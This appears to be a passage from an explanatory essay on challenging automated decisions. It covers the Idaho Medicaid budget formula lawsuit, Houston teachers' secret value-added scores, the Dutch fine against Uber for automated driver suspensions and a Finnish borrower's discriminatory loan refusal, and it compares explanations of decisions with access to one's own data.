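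The department attached a copy of the participant's form and calculation to each notice, but the notices did not explain why the budget had fallen. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held on appeal that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because people could not prepare a response. As with SHAP, the choice of comparison mattered. The calculation compared the participant's budget with the formula's starting sum, but to dispute a cut, she needed a comparison with the previous year, including which answers had changed and what evidence the assessor had for changing them. The district court rejected the department's third proposed notice in 2016, partly because it let assessors tick a box to confirm that they had "verified" a change without saying how.

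#### The discarded records

Through the lawsuit, the participants' lawyers obtained documents about the formula and sworn testimony from the department's analyst. These showed that the department had used few of its records to build the formula.

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Participant records from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| After removing about 1,300 plainly erroneous records | about 2,212 |
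| After removing 643 whose Medicaid numbers matched nothing in the department's systems | about 1,569 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Usable by the software | 733 |

One of the records with incomplete or unbelievable information gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The software rejected 265 of the 998 records it loaded, and the department did not find out why at the time. A later analysis showed that crucial information about people's needs was missing. The District Court said that 66% of the original sample went unused, which fits a calculation based on the 2,212 records left after the first removal. Of all 3,512 records, 79% went unused.

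The department argued that the remaining sample was still statistically significant. But a large sample reduces only chance variation, not the bias that arises when some groups' records are more likely to be missing. The analyst had found that one region was substantially underrepresented, which he attributed to a change in record-keeping there. Suppose (these figures are invented) that people in that region needed $5,000 more care a year, and made up 15% of participants but only 5% of the records. A formula that ignored region would set budgets $500 too low on average, however many records the department used. Judge B. Lynn Winmill concluded more generally that so many known errors were a sign of substantial unknown errors and poor quality control.

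The formula's results gave further reason to doubt it. One official estimated that it gave up to 10% of participants too little, and another estimated that about 15% needed a higher budget. The department replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but the District Court pointed out that hundreds of people could still have too little. Before the department stopped offering human reconsideration, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People with inadequate budgets were probably more likely to ask for reconsideration, so this figure can't be applied to all budgets. The department had never checked how many budgets were insufficient, and it had not recalculated the formula every year, although it knew that it should.

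The court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating due process. Experts for the two sides disagreed about how to fix it, so the judge ordered the department to work out a plan with the participants' lawyers and to test the formula regularly.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of an individual budget could not have exposed the discarded records. It would have listed the starting sum and each adjustment, but those amounts do not show whether they were calculated from 733 records or 3,512. Documents and testimony exposed the fault, and the results of human reviews supported that evidence. The duty to explain still mattered, because the participants' first successful legal claim was that the notices were inadequate. The injunction that followed restored the earlier budgets and required the department to release documents it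 had used in its calculations.

#### Mistakes in a participant's own record

The formula also depended on scores from a 20-page booklet about what each person could do. Assessors copied the scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets and added them up. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at parts of the booklet but could not copy them or use them at an appeal hearing, because a publisher owned the copyright. They therefore could not prove at the hearing that the booklet contained an error. The District Court found that this restriction also violated due process.

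Even with the booklet, many participants could not have managed an appeal alone. At least 859 had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. Even an accurate explanation would have been of little use to participants who could not read the notice. Managers could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, but no written rule defined the phrase, and the department did not tell people why it rejected their requests. The court ordered the department to define the standard and to make sure that each participant had a suitable representative.

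The case also shows how expensive it is to examine a simple formula. The court awarded the participants' lawyers $400,234.26 for four years of work, some of which went into investigating the formula. The litigation also delayed repairs, because the department had received legal advice to stop testing and improving the formula while the case continued. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (June 2016) dealt with rights to inspect and copy the data and methods behind the budgets. The parties also reached a settlement that required a new system. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the participants, the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the process, and the state had still not introduced a fair system.

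### Teachers in Houston

The lawyers in Idaho eventually saw the data, but teachers in Houston, Texas, challenged scores that they could not check. The school district used a private company's statistical model to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could decline to renew the contracts of teachers with low scores. The company treated the calculation as a trade secret, and the district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information they received. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake, because recalculating one teacher's score could change the scores of others.

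In 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial, reasoning that they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. It rejected their argument that using the scores at all was irrational. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

The court faulted the procedure because a typing error or a bug in the program could have led to someone losing their job without anyone being able to detect the mistake. It did not find that any particular teacher's score was wrong. A list of reasons for a low score would not have solved the problem, since the same error would have affected the reasons. To check a score, a teacher would have needed the data and a way to repeat the calculation. But the constitutional argument that succeeded in Idaho and Houston applies to public bodies, so someone refused by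 a private lender has to rely on other laws.

### Uber drivers and a Finnish borrower

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began when a human rights association complained to the French regulator, CNIL, in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. No human took part in these decisions, and the drivers lost their income from the platform.

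The authority also found that Uber had failed to inform drivers about the automated decisions. The violations took place from 2018 to 2022, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026) reports. Uber says it abandoned the policies years ago, and it plans to appeal.

As in Houston, the published findings concern the procedure, so the fine is not evidence that the software was inaccurate. To establish that no human reviewed a suspension, a regulator needs to know how the company made its decisions but doesn't need to know how the software calculated a fraud risk. Human review might have caught mistakes, but reviewers who saw only the software's output and a persuasive explanation might have approved the same suspensions.

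The Dutch draft guidance describes a case in which an explanation did expose the problem, PPC Land reports. A lender had automatically rejected a Finnish man's loan application. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish. Discrimination law protects both characteristics, so he did not need to know whether men or Finnish speakers defaulted more often. Górski's distinction between causes and justifications applies here. The explanation showed what caused the rejection, but under discrimination law he had reason not to accept that as a justification. A counterfactual about the man's income would have been just as faithful to the model but would not have revealed that his sex and language affected the decision.

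### Explanations compared with access to data

The cases involve several kinds of fault, and the two kinds of rights reveal different ones. The table applies both kinds of rights to faults the lender in the loan example might have made, assuming that every explanation is faithful.

| Fault | Explanation of the decision | Access to one's own data |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's late payments are on file | Reveals it only if the lender lists late payments and she recognises the error | Reveals it if she checks that entry |
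| The lender filled a missing payment history with the average | Usually hides it, because the contribution is zero | Reveals it only if the lender marks the entry as an estimate |
| The model takes points off for her sex | Reveals it if the lender tests or reports that factor | Doesn't reveal it, because her recorded sex is correct |
| Clerks recorded some repaid loans in the training data as defaults | Doesn't reveal it | Doesn't reveal it, because those are other people's records |

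If the applicant's record contains an error, access to the data is the more direct remedy, because she knows whether she paid late and can object without understanding the model. To meet Freiesleben and colleagues' standard for reversing the refusal, she would also have to show that correcting the error changes the result.

Neither right helps with faulty training data. In Idaho, nobody could have detected the discarded records by checking their own files. The AI Act's rules on datasets address such faults, but they depend on developers and regulators to find them. An applicant who suspected such a fault would have to persuade a regulator to investigate or obtain the evidence in a lawsuit.

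### Errors that never reach a court

Court cases cannot show how often automated systems make mistakes, because people have to notice a mistake before they can challenge it. The Idaho participants could compare their new budgets with their old ones, and suspended drivers knew that they had lost work. A loan applicant whose lender filled a gap in her record with an estimate has no earlier decision to compare with, and the lender's letter may give a plausible reason for the decision. Errors in people's favour are even less likely to lead to a lawsuit, because a participant whose budget was too generous, for example, had no reason to complain.

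People must also know their rights and be able to pursue them. In a survey for the Dutch authority, nearly two in five people did not know they could request human intervention in automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026). Organisations with lawyers supported the Idaho participants and the Uber drivers, and a union supported the Houston teachers. Someone with a small individual loss is unlikely to get such support. Even serious faults can take years to emerge. According to Computable, Aleid Wolfsen, head of the Dutch authority, said that problems with fraud-risk algorithms at the tax administration and the student finance agency came to light late. He said more openness from the agencies and more alert judges would have prevented much suffering.

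Court records can also make explanations look less useful than they are. If an explanation leads a borrower to a false entry and the lender corrects it within a week, the error never reaches court. Suppose explanations revealed 1,000 errors in a year and lenders corrected 990 of them without a lawsuit, while documents obtained in lawsuits revealed another 20. Court records would contain 10 errors found through explanations and 20 found through documents, although explanations had revealed 50 times as many. The cases show that explanations can miss serious faults, but not which method finds the most.

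A regulator could estimate how many errors go unnoticed only by examining decisions that nobody had challenged. It could select 300 loan refusals at random and check each one against evidence from outside the lender's files, such as bank statements from the applicants. If it found no wrongful refusals, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all refusals were wrong in ways that the check could detect. The Idaho department could have made a similar check of its budgets before any participant sued.
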